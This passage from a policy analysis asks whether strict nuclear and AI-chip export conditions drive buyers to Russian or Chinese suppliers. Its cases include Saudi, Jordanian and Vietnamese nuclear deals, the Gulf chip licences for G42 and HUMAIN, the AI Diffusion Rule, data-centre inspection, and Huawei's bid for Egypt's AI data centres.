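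Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and could still make the agreement with Saudi Arabia harder to carry out. Congress has attached conditions to an existing agreement before, when it made licences for nuclear exports to China depend on a certification about China's conduct. Trump has also added the condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the text of the agreement does not require this.

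### Jordan and Vietnam

Jordan is poor in energy but has uranium, and it too refused to renounce enrichment. Khaled Toukan, who ran its atomic energy commission, argued that the country should not give up its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jordan signed cooperation agreements with Russia and China, among others, and in 2013 chose Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, to build two reactors for about $10 billion.

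Of the three buyers that resisted, Jordan comes closest to the switching that critics describe, but the reactors were never built. Russia would pay for only about half, and Jordan could not raise the rest on terms it liked. In 2018 it dropped the plan and began looking at smaller reactors. Jordan still has no power reactor, only a research reactor from South Korea, and it does not appear to have signed a 123 agreement since.

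Vietnam ordered its first two reactors from Russia in October 2010, with a Russian state loan, and arranged for Japan to build another two. American conditions do not explain either choice well. According to press reports in August 2010, American negotiators were already prepared to let Vietnam keep the right to enrich. Japan was also hardly a less careful supplier. Vietnam's parliament cancelled both projects in 2016, mainly because of their cost, and the government revived the programme in late 2024 and reopened talks with Russia.

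In its 2014 nuclear agreement with the United States, Vietnam stated that it intended to rely on the world market for fuel, but it accepted no binding ban on enrichment. Some analysts called this the "silver standard". It gave the United States much of what it wanted without asking Vietnam to renounce a legal right, although a statement of intent is much easier to abandon than a treaty obligation.

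| Buyer | Response to the ban | Russian or Chinese deals | Power reactors built | 123 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Accepted | Cooperation agreement with Russia | Four, from South Korea | 2009, with the ban |
| Saudi Arabia | Refused | Cooperation agreements with both; no reactor order | None | Signed 2026, without the ban |
| Jordan | Refused | Chose Russian reactors in 2013, dropped them in 2018 | None | None |
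| Vietnam | Refused a binding ban | Ordered Russian reactors in 2010, cancelled in 2016, talks since reopened | None | 2014, with a statement of intent |

None of the three buyers that resisted has a Russian or Chinese power reactor. Financing and building a reactor takes many years, during which a buyer can change its mind, so a signed agreement with a rival supplier is a very early sign of switching. A count of such agreements in 2015 would have shown three buyers lost to Moscow.

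### How Russian terms compare

If these buyers had gone to Russia, the effect would have depended on what Russia requires of its customers. Most Western experts assumed that it required little. Brookings described Russia as "believed to be less demanding" than the United States and more tolerant of countries acquiring enrichment. A senior State Department official spoke of a "vicious circle" in which American companies lost sales, Russia gained influence and standards fell.

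Stulberg and Darsey pointed out that such claims rested on a few cases and on Russia's commercial behaviour, not on its agreements. They therefore collected 102 framework agreements for nuclear cooperation, 58 Russian and 44 American, that were in force for at least a year between 1990 and 2020 or that the governments signed in that time. Russia is one of the few suppliers besides the United States whose law requires such an agreement before its companies can start a nuclear project abroad, which makes the two sets of texts reasonably comparable. The researchers scored each one in four areas:

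- safeguards: which IAEA requirements the partner must meet;
- direct transfers: limits on handing over sensitive or weapons-related technology;
- the fuel cycle: limits on enrichment, reprocessing and similar activities;
- retransfers: limits on passing supplies to another country.

Several analysts scored each agreement in four areas and settled on a single score for each area. They converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them to get one figure for the agreement. To follow a supplier over time, they averaged the figures for all its agreements in force each year.

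American agreements scored consistently high in all four areas, while Russian ones varied far more. Nearly a quarter of the Russian agreements (roughly 14) fell in the bottom third of the scale, about half (roughly 29) in the middle and a fifth (roughly 12) in the top third. Russia was therefore willing to accept weaker terms from some partners, as its critics said.

But the Russian average rose sharply in every area after 2010, just as Russia was pushing hardest to sell reactors. Nearly half of its agreements date from that period. Russia even went beyond American practice on direct transfers. Its newer agreements provide for used fuel to go back to Russia and bar exports of dual-use and weapons-related technology unless the governments formally amend the text. Russia's agreements also improved with countries without nuclear power and in the Middle East, where those with Jordan, Kuwait,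 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were stronger than its older ones with Egypt, Iran and Syria. The researchers concluded that competition in these markets was "far from a systematic 'race to the bottom'".

This matters for the last link in the backfire claim. If Russia takes the used fuel away, the buyer can't separate plutonium from it. A Russian reactor sold on those terms could be safer in this respect than an American one sold without conditions, which would put Ra below R0 and rule out a backfire. The risk from enrichment would remain, however. Russia is more permissive about enrichment, and most of the concern about Saudi Arabia is about it.

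### Limits of the scores

Averaging scores across four areas can hide differences in the one that matters most. An agreement that scored 100 for safeguards, direct transfers and retransfers but 0 for the fuel cycle would average 75. One that scored 70 in every area would look slightly weaker, although it restricted enrichment and the first did not. The finding that Russian terms tightened in all four areas reduces this concern somewhat, but a buyer like Saudi Arabia cares mostly about the fuel cycle.

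The American average has a selection problem because it counts only buyers that accepted the American terms. Saudi Arabia and Jordan would not accept them, so they had no American agreement in the data. Stricter demands raise the average even if they drive away half the buyers. Testing the backfire claim requires comparing the terms a particular buyer got from Russia with those it would have accepted from the United States, but buyers that refused have no American agreement to compare.

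The scores also measure the text of agreements, not how suppliers behave. Russia's agreement with Iran is among the weakest Russia has signed, yet Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. A supplier could also sign a strict agreement and then ignore violations. Rosatom has both promoted and regulated Russian reactor exports since 2007, so it has a commercial reason to be lenient.

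Stulberg and Darsey say they have not established causes. Russia may have tightened its terms because of competition with American standards, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted stricter rules in 2011, or because more customers meant more risk for Russia. They also compared the agreements with an index of how well countries guard against nuclear theft. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Jordan improved by 5 per cent or more on the index, but so did Egypt and Syria, whose agreements with Russia are weak. That suggests the wording of the agreements had little to do with the improvements.

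The evidence here does not cover China, which is a serious gap because critics of AI export conditions worry mostly about careless Chinese suppliers. China has announced at least 14 nuclear cooperation agreements since 2010 but does not make the texts readily available. Pakistan is the only foreign country where it has built power reactors so far, so its record is much shorter than Russia's.

The data also end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*, finds that since the invasion Russia has stayed in nuclear institutions and reinforced its role in them, while challenging Western interpretations of the rules. Stulberg and Darsey had hoped that Moscow and Washington would jointly press buyers to accept the Additional Protocol. That now looks unlikely, especially because Washington has stopped demanding it of Saudi Arabia.

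### Why Russia sells more reactors

By 2020 Russia had more than 60 per cent of the international market for building and operating reactors. Between 1990 and 2019 it began building 14 reactors abroad, while American companies and their joint ventures began seven. If American conditions caused this gap, Russia should have done best among buyers that objected to them.

The enrichment ban doesn't explain Russia's two big reactor sales in the Middle East. Turkey chose Russian reactors in 2010 and Egypt did so in 2015. Both already had 123 agreements with Washington, and neither agreement contained the ban. Russia offered to finance most of the construction in both countries, and no American company could offer anything close to that at the time. From 2015 to 2019 the U.S. Export-Import Bank didn't have enough board members to approve a large loan.

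Russia also sells a package in which one state company, Rosatom, can build the reactor, supply fuel for its whole life, train the staff and in some cases take back the waste. This is valuable to a country starting from nothing, and two parts of it also make weapons harder to develop. Guaranteed fuel gives the buyer less reason to enrich uranium, and sending back used fuel leaves it with nothing to reprocess. The Arms Control Association argues that Rosatom would rather sell fuel for decades than help a customer make its own. Because the seller profits from these safeguards and the buyer welcomes them, they are unlikely to drive buyers away.

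The American nuclear industry would have struggled on any terms. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after huge overruns on reactors in Georgia and South Carolina, and the two in Georgia ended up costing more than $30 billion and were about seven years late. American companies could still win orders, and they sold reactors to China in these years. But looser terms have not been enough to win orders elsewhere. The Bush administration argued that its agreement with India would lead to reactor sales, but since 2008 no American company has sold India a reactor. One deterrent was India's liability law, which exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Vietnam got softer terms in 2014 but ordered no American reactors either. The Emirates did not object to the strictest terms but still preferred the Korean offer.

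These buyers are too few and too different to estimate how many sales American companies lost because of the ban. Price and financing seem to have decided most of the purchases. Saudi Arabia is the main exception, because American companies could not bid there without an agreement. Even there, they have so far lost only the chance to compete for reactors that nobody has built.

### What an exception costs

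For Saudi Arabia the ban amounted to a refusal, as the Pressler Amendment did for Pakistan, so Washington had to judge how likely the kingdom was to go to a rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's sale would cause 14 units of harm (Ra), a looser American agreement would cause 8, and waiting would cause none. Loosening the terms then reduces expected harm only if the chance that the buyer would otherwise go to a rival is above 8/14, or 57 per cent. Saudi Arabia waited for more than a decade, which makes it hard to believe the chance was that high, although the kingdom might not have waited for ever.

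Other buyers may then ask for the same terms. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Emirati agreement allows for revision if the United States gives a neighbour an easier deal. If the Emirates moved from the strict terms (6 units) to the looser ones (8 units), the exception would add 2 units there and raise the break-even chance for Saudi Arabia to 10/14, or 71 per cent. The clause applies only to American terms, so a Russian enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would alarm the Emirates but not entitle them to a new agreement. They may not want one, since they chose to ban enrichment at home.

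South Korea was already negotiating over enrichment after Trump dropped American opposition in November 2025, though without any transfer of American technology. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 2011 rules discourage sales of enrichment technology to countries without the Additional Protocol or an approved equivalent. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to oppose the agreement, warns that they "may add similar incentives to their own offers" if the United States abandons its opposition to spreading the technology. In that case the United States, the stricter supplier, would have started the race to the bottom that Stulberg and Darsey did not find before 2020.

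## AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirates accepted the strictest American nuclear terms and Saudi Arabia refused them, but both agreed to conditions on American AI chips. The two countries are a useful test of whether strict conditions push partners toward less careful suppliers, because they could afford any supplier's chips and already bought other technology from China.

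In the summer of 2023, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to some Middle Eastern customers. A broader rule, meant to close loopholes in the export limits on China, took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From then on, neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia could import Nvidia's best chips without American permission.

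### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. It used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that it could pass American technology to China. In December 2023, about three weeks after the broader rule took effect, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

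Microsoft said in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, as Varma notes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a security agreement worked out with the US and UAE governments. Its text is not public, but The New York Times reported that G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

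G42 gave up a Chinese supplier to keep an American one, whereas the claim that strict conditions backfire predicts the opposite. The evidence that G42 removed the Chinese supplier's equipment is weaker. It consists mainly of the company's own statements and the US government's later willingness to sell to it.

The Emirati government had resisted similar pressure a few years earlier. The United States was uneasy about selling it F-35s while the country's mobile networks used Huawei equipment. In December 2021 the Emirati government suspended the F-35 talks, citing the cost and limits on how it could use the aircraft, and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is a good aircraft, though not a stealth fighter, and France made fewer demands. In 2023 no seller outside the United States offered an AI chip that compared as well with Nvidia's as the Rafale did with the F-35.

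### The AI Diffusion Rule

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners had almost unrestricted access to AI chips, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes had none. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier with most other countries.

Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 did not count toward this cap and needed only a notice to BIS. A local company that qualified as a "validated end user" could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that. To qualify, it needed approval from four American departments and had to show that it was cutting its reliance on Chinese suppliers.

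Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a similar status, which would let them build data centres in middle-tier countries. They had to meet 19 requirements, which covered reporting where they installed chips, securing them in transit, vetting staff, keeping records and disposing of old hardware. The strictest requirements were for protecting model weights, such as limiting how fast anyone could copy data out of the system. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

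The rule partly relaxed the limits on Gulf buyers, who already needed a licence for every advanced chip. CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome the added clarity. CSIS thought Malaysia would lose most, because it was building data centres quickly and had faced no such limits before.

The caps would not have held G42 back much if it had qualified as a validated company. CSIS counts one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips as about 3.8 H100s, so the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 were equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the basic cap for the whole country. But it is only a third above the limit for a single validated company at the end of 2025, and less than half the limit for 2026.

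BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The same day, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law and that penalties could include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Because Washington was loosening its own terms while making the main substitute riskier to buy, it is harder to credit either step alone with keeping customers.

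### From announcement to delivery

While President Trump was in the Gulf that week, Nvidia announced it would sell HUMAIN, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, 18,000 GB300 chips in a first phase. The Emirates and the United States agreed on a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, starting with a 1-gigawatt site. Press reports said the Emirates could receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

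The announced chips still needed licences. The Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and HUMAIN on 19 November 2025, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The approvals were a core part of the strategy set out in the May agreements, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

| Date | Recipient | Chips | Known delivery |
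|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 policy change | Microsoft, in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | Delivered, according to Microsoft |
| May 2025 | HUMAIN | 18,000 GB300s announced | None until licensed |
| May 2025 | G42 and American companies in the Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year reported | None until licensed |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s licensed | No public count |
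| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s licensed | No public count |
| November 2025 | HUMAIN | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s licensed | Some AMD chips running by August 2026 |

The Microsoft figures come from a November 2025 blog post by Smith. They show that chips were reaching the Emirates under strict licences well before G42 got its own approval, although those chips went to data centres that an American company controlled.

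Little public information is available about what the November approvals required. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, so the two sides may not yet have settled every detail.

There appears to be no public count of the chips that G42 or HUMAIN has received. The best evidence of delivery is from Saudi Arabia, where data centre systems using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were serving HUMAIN's customers by the end of August 2026 (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that HUMAIN added 84 megawatts of planned Nvidia capacity in October, 50 of them for an unnamed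 American customer. That would run about 42,000 GB300s, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling. But this capacity is only planned, and the war with Iran is another possible cause of delay for anyone building in the Gulf. Nvidia said in October that its plans there "have not changed" (Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026)).

### The terms in late 2026

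The Emirates now have easier terms than Saudi Arabia. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 kept the general licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Emirates but exempted a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
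- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

To keep their status after April without applying again, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. If it means moving their headquarters or selling control to Americans, it would be a much heavier demand than an inspection.

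The rule addresses delay more than safeguards. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days whether to add a new recipient to the list, and BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year. But the rule sets no security standard for the chips that listed recipients get without a licence. Those recipients must still obey the rules against prohibited uses and users, and Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built security systems to satisfy earlier approvals. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), though Core42 benefits directly from it.

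Saudi Arabia has no such list. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia's, so HUMAIN still needs BIS's approval for more chips.

Qatar's terms are the best public description of what Gulf buyers accept. On 23 November 2026, Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal sets requirements on physical access, remote access and checking customers' identities, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", so G42 and HUMAIN presumably accepted similar terms.

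Washington also promotes exports through the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order created in July 2025. The programme supports packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, but exporters must still comply with export controls. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that it had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials had expected. The applicants are American-led groups of companies, so the number reflects sellers' interest more than buyers'. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

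### What the conditions did

Neither buyer is publicly known to have bought Chinese AI chips in any quantity, and Huawei had few to offer. When HUMAIN wanted a second supplier, it chose AMD, which is subject to the same American export rules.

The American conditions had less effect on the Gulf states' other ties with China. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) cites a database at the news outlet Alhurra that lists dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company, and much of the activity is in surveillance and smart cities. Conditions on advanced chips barely affect this business, so the Gulf's acceptance of them offers little reassurance to people worried about how governments watch their citizens.

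In September 2026, HUMAIN also announced an Arabic language model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)). Conditions on chip exports can stop MiniMax from using HUMAIN's American chips without permission, but they do not stop HUMAIN from buying models that MiniMax develops elsewhere.

The long wait for chips is separate from the safety conditions. G42 said in December 2023 that it was giving up Chinese hardware, and it got its own approval almost two years later. The last six months of that wait came after both governments had announced a deal. Press reports in October 2025 said the Commerce Department was holding back licences until the Emirates firmed up the investments they had promised in the United States. That condition has nothing to do with safety, and dropping every inspection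 and security standard would not have made the chips arrive sooner.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia turned to Huawei, even though a two-year wait is the kind of treatment expected to push buyers there. This is good evidence that rich buyers who want the best chips will put up with a lot while no rival can supply them. It is weaker evidence about a poorer government that would be content with a few thousand older chips.

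Washington softened its terms for the Emirates, but there is little sign that it did so because of a threat to buy Chinese chips. The reasons given in the July rule are the Emirates' help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and better Emirati export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Governments seldom admit to giving in to a threat, so the official reasons don't rule one out. But the most prominent warnings about China came from Americans. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued publicly in May 2025 that refusing the Gulf would push it toward China, so the Emirates had little need to make that argument themselves.

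### Whether the Diffusion Rule would have driven partners away

CSIS expected the rule to do its damage through a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift away from U.S. control". It accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was one or two generations behind. But it thought middle-tier governments would resent a rule designed to keep them a generation behind the frontier, and would see that controls aimed at China could also be used against them. Some might jointly build simpler AI technology of their own. Others might adopt openly released models, because the rule restricted the weights of private models but not of published ones.

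ITIF thought a substitute was closer, citing analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. Even if they were right, the H100 was no longer the best chip on offer. By CSIS's conversion, a buyer would need nearly four H100-class chips to match one GB300, and would have to power and cool all of them.

The other view is that nobody knows whether the rule would have pushed partners away, because it "has never been enforced", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). No country reached its cap, and no company was refused validated end user status. Defenders of the rule therefore have no examples of partners who stayed under it, and the Gulf deals of May 2025 don't show that withdrawing it kept the Emirates from turning to other suppliers.

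This second view is right about the rule itself, but we still have some evidence. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia spent two years under licensing that was in some ways stricter than the rule, and they didn't switch suppliers. We can't infer from this how countries like Malaysia would have reacted, because they would have lost access they already had. People tend to object more to losing something than to never having had it, and Malaysian companies had already planned data centres around unrestricted supply. The licence requirement that Malaysia and four other countries have faced since November 2026 will be a better test, but it is only a few weeks old.

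The way the rule was withdrawn also caused some uncertainty. BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and promised a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there would be no replacement. After a ruling by Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to judge for themselves how much risk to take. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, 18 months after saying it would.

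### Checking a data centre

An inspector at a data centre has to answer two different questions: whether the chips are still there, and who is using them.

The first is fairly easy. Inspectors can compare serial numbers on the chips with the seller's shipping records. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, so 35,000 of them fill about 490 racks, which a small team could count in a day or two. If inspectors instead test individual chips at random, they don't need to test many. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are missing or fake. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

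1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only 0.1 per cent of the chips, or 35, are missing, the same sample would detect the loss about 26 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore finds large thefts reliably but often misses small ones, which is acceptable if the concern is the training of leading models.

Between visits, software can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. China is more than twice as far away. Nvidia has developed software that does this, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making some form of location check compulsory. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, Nvidia also announced a larger export control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia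 announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

The second question is harder because a chip can stay in its rack while someone in Shanghai uses it over the internet. Inspectors have to examine customer records, find out who owns each customer and compare the bills with logs of each customer's computing use. A large training job is hard to hide in those logs because it keeps thousands of chips busy at once for weeks. But a customer can split its work among several shell companies or data centres. The November 2026 rule tries to address this by checking ownership and counting linked data centres as one.

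The operator keeps most of these records, and American companies face prosecution at home if they falsify them. That threat of prosecution is probably the main safeguard in the Qatar deal, which puts two thirds of the chips in American-run data centres. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates, but one officer can't monitor every login at a data centre that may have thousands of users.

### Leverage after delivery

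An American supplier has less control over an AI chip after delivery than over a fighter jet. An F-16 needs a steady supply of American parts, as Pakistan and Turkey found, while a chip in a well-run data centre can work for years with little attention. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, so it can't turn them off remotely. It can refuse to repair or replace chips, which would slowly shrink a large installation as they fail. It can also withhold software updates, which would leave security flaws unfixed and might make new models harder to run. But the chips would still run older models, and a determined buyer could probably get the updates through someone else.

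Refusing further licences is a stronger penalty because the technology improves quickly. CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a buyer cut off for four years would be using chips less than a quarter as fast as the newest ones. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives Washington a chance to check the company's behaviour before it buys more. This leverage depends on the American lead over Huawei. If a rival's newest chips were better than the American ones a buyer already had, losing American supply would matter much less.

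The November 2026 rule adds legal penalties that still apply after the chips are exported. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. BIS can bar individual companies from receiving American technology, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export status.

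Washington might not use such penalties against a close partner. It ended its restrictions on Pakistan when it needed help in Afghanistan, and in 2026 it needs the Emirates' help against Iran. An Emirati company that broke its terms might reasonably expect a warning before losing its chips.

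## Huawei's bid for Egypt's AI data centres

The Gulf states are rich and want large numbers of the best chips. Egypt has far less money and wants a much smaller system, so it is closer to the kind of buyer Huawei might win. In August 2026 news broke that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington was trying to put together a rival offer. Stout uses this bid as his example of American restrictions helping Huawei.

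### The tender and the two offers

Egypt's tender does not appear to be public. Most of the public information comes from Huawei's 102-page proposal, which Bloomberg News obtained. An Arabic version of Bloomberg's report, الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), gives the main terms. Huawei offered 1,408 of its newest chips, the Ascend 950 series, for a cloud service where the government could train AI models. Another 600 chips, either Ascend 950s or older 910Bs, would go into two clusters for running trained models. Huawei planned to build it all in 12 months.

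The data centres would support the military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. Their software would recognise people and vehicles using Egypt's national population database and let officials watch a whole city on one screen. One slide with examples of video applications showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Both companies have been on a US trade blacklist since 2019.

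When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium. It is unclear whether this led to an offer. According to Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), the United States presented a competing proposal. But Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*, published just before the Chinese president arrived on 1 September, said it was not known whether anyone had submitted a formal American offer.

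The American terms for using the system are also unknown. TheCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, a technology analyst's note, says neither bidder would restrict how Egypt used it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the American bid may not have existed yet and Washington could still attach conditions through an export licence.

### The Nvidia data centre is probably a separate project

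On 9 September, a week after Xi's visit, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, announced a $1 billion AI data centre using Nvidia technology. Lee's headline said the big deal had gone to Washington, and readers could easily take this to mean that Huawei had lost the tender. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) also mentions the two projects together, but doesn't call one the result of the other.

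The details suggest they are different contracts. The Nvidia project belongs to three companies, whose roles Williams describes in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, will run the centre and rent out computing power. Vodafone Business will provide cloud services and bring in corporate customers, and Elsewedy Electric will handle construction and power.

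| | Huawei's bid | Nvidia-based centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Egyptian government, including the military | Companies and others renting computing power |
| Partners | Huawei and iFlytek | Vodafone Business, Cassava and Elsewedy |
| Size | 2,008 chips | 20 megawatts at first, 200 planned |
| Schedule | 12 months | Three years for the first phase |
| Cost | Not disclosed | $200 million for the first phase, about $1 billion in all |

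The sizes are especially hard to reconcile. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts would run about 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, but Bloomberg reported that Huawei's whole offer was equivalent to only a few hundred top Nvidia chips.

The projects could still be connected. The government might rent computing power from the Nvidia centre and decide it no longer needs its own. Lee also notes that Hindi met an American consortium of data centre developers after Xi left, but that meeting may have been about another project, because Egypt has several under way. In November an American company, Aedan Looking Glass, and a Saudi-backed developer announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

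Thompson (2026) wrote on 8 September that Egypt had yet to announce a decision on the tender, and there appears to be no public record of an award by early December. The Nvidia centre isn't a completed American sale either, and Williams found no reports of construction milestones or customer contracts for it by 7 November. Cassava's record is also a reason for caution, since it promised Nvidia computing power in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026.

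### Whether American licensing pushed Egypt toward Huawei

Since 2023, companies have needed American approval to send advanced AI chips to Egypt, but there is no public sign that Egypt or a supplier applied for a licence for the government data centres, or that Washington refused or delayed one. TheCUBE Research says the requirement had not been a barrier because there had been so few sales to Egypt. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, American AI companies had not seen Egypt as a target market, and the Trump administration had not made it a priority in its AI diplomacy. This evidence suggests that Huawei's opportunity came more from a lack of American interest in Egypt than from American export conditions.

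A licence requirement can still deter a buyer who expects a long wait and so never applies. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, describes the AI Diffusion Rule as "exclusion by default" and notes that Egypt was never going to be in its top tier. But that rule would hardly have affected an order this small. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100. If the 950 series does about as well, 2,008 of them would match the performance of roughly 1,200 H100s, fewer than the 1,699 that a middle-tier country could have ordered with only a notice to BIS. For a small buyer like Egypt, the Diffusion Rule, which critics attacked as too strict, would have been easier to meet than the licence requirement that remained after Washington dropped the rule.

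Price and finance may matter more than licensing, although Egypt has not disclosed what Huawei would charge. In a note, TheCUBE Research argues that finance will decide the contract. Egypt has more than $165 billion of external debt, its income from the Suez Canal has fallen, and it has doubled its currency swap line with China. The firm says Huawei's offer is in a currency Egypt can get, and that a dollar offer without a cheap loan couldn't compete. If so, Egypt could choose Huawei even if Washington abolished its licences. But the firm gives no source for the bid's currency, and the note's author sells assessments to governments considering such purchases.

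The best support for the backfire claim comes from Mohamed Azzam, a technology expert who told Alhurra that Huawei's chips cost less and may be easier to get while the United States restricts access to its own. He said these restrictions could lead developing countries to buy weaker systems from other suppliers. This is plausible, but Azzam is an outsider describing what buyers might do. No Egyptian official has publicly given American licensing as the reason for considering Huawei.

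Neither the Chinese nor the American option clearly gives Egypt more control over its data. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that keeping servers in Egypt does not guarantee local control of the software, encryption keys and updates. According to theCUBE Research, Huawei and iFlytek would operate the system, and Chinese law can require them to help China's intelligence services. American law can also require companies such as Microsoft to hand over data they hold abroad. A government that wanted full control would have to negotiate for it with either side.

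Huawei would probably have bid whatever the American rules were. It has worked in Egypt for 25 years and opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024. Alhurra reports that Huawei plans to invest $300 million in the country over five years. It already had the customers, staff and political contacts that Stout expects a first AI sale to create.

### How good Huawei's chips are

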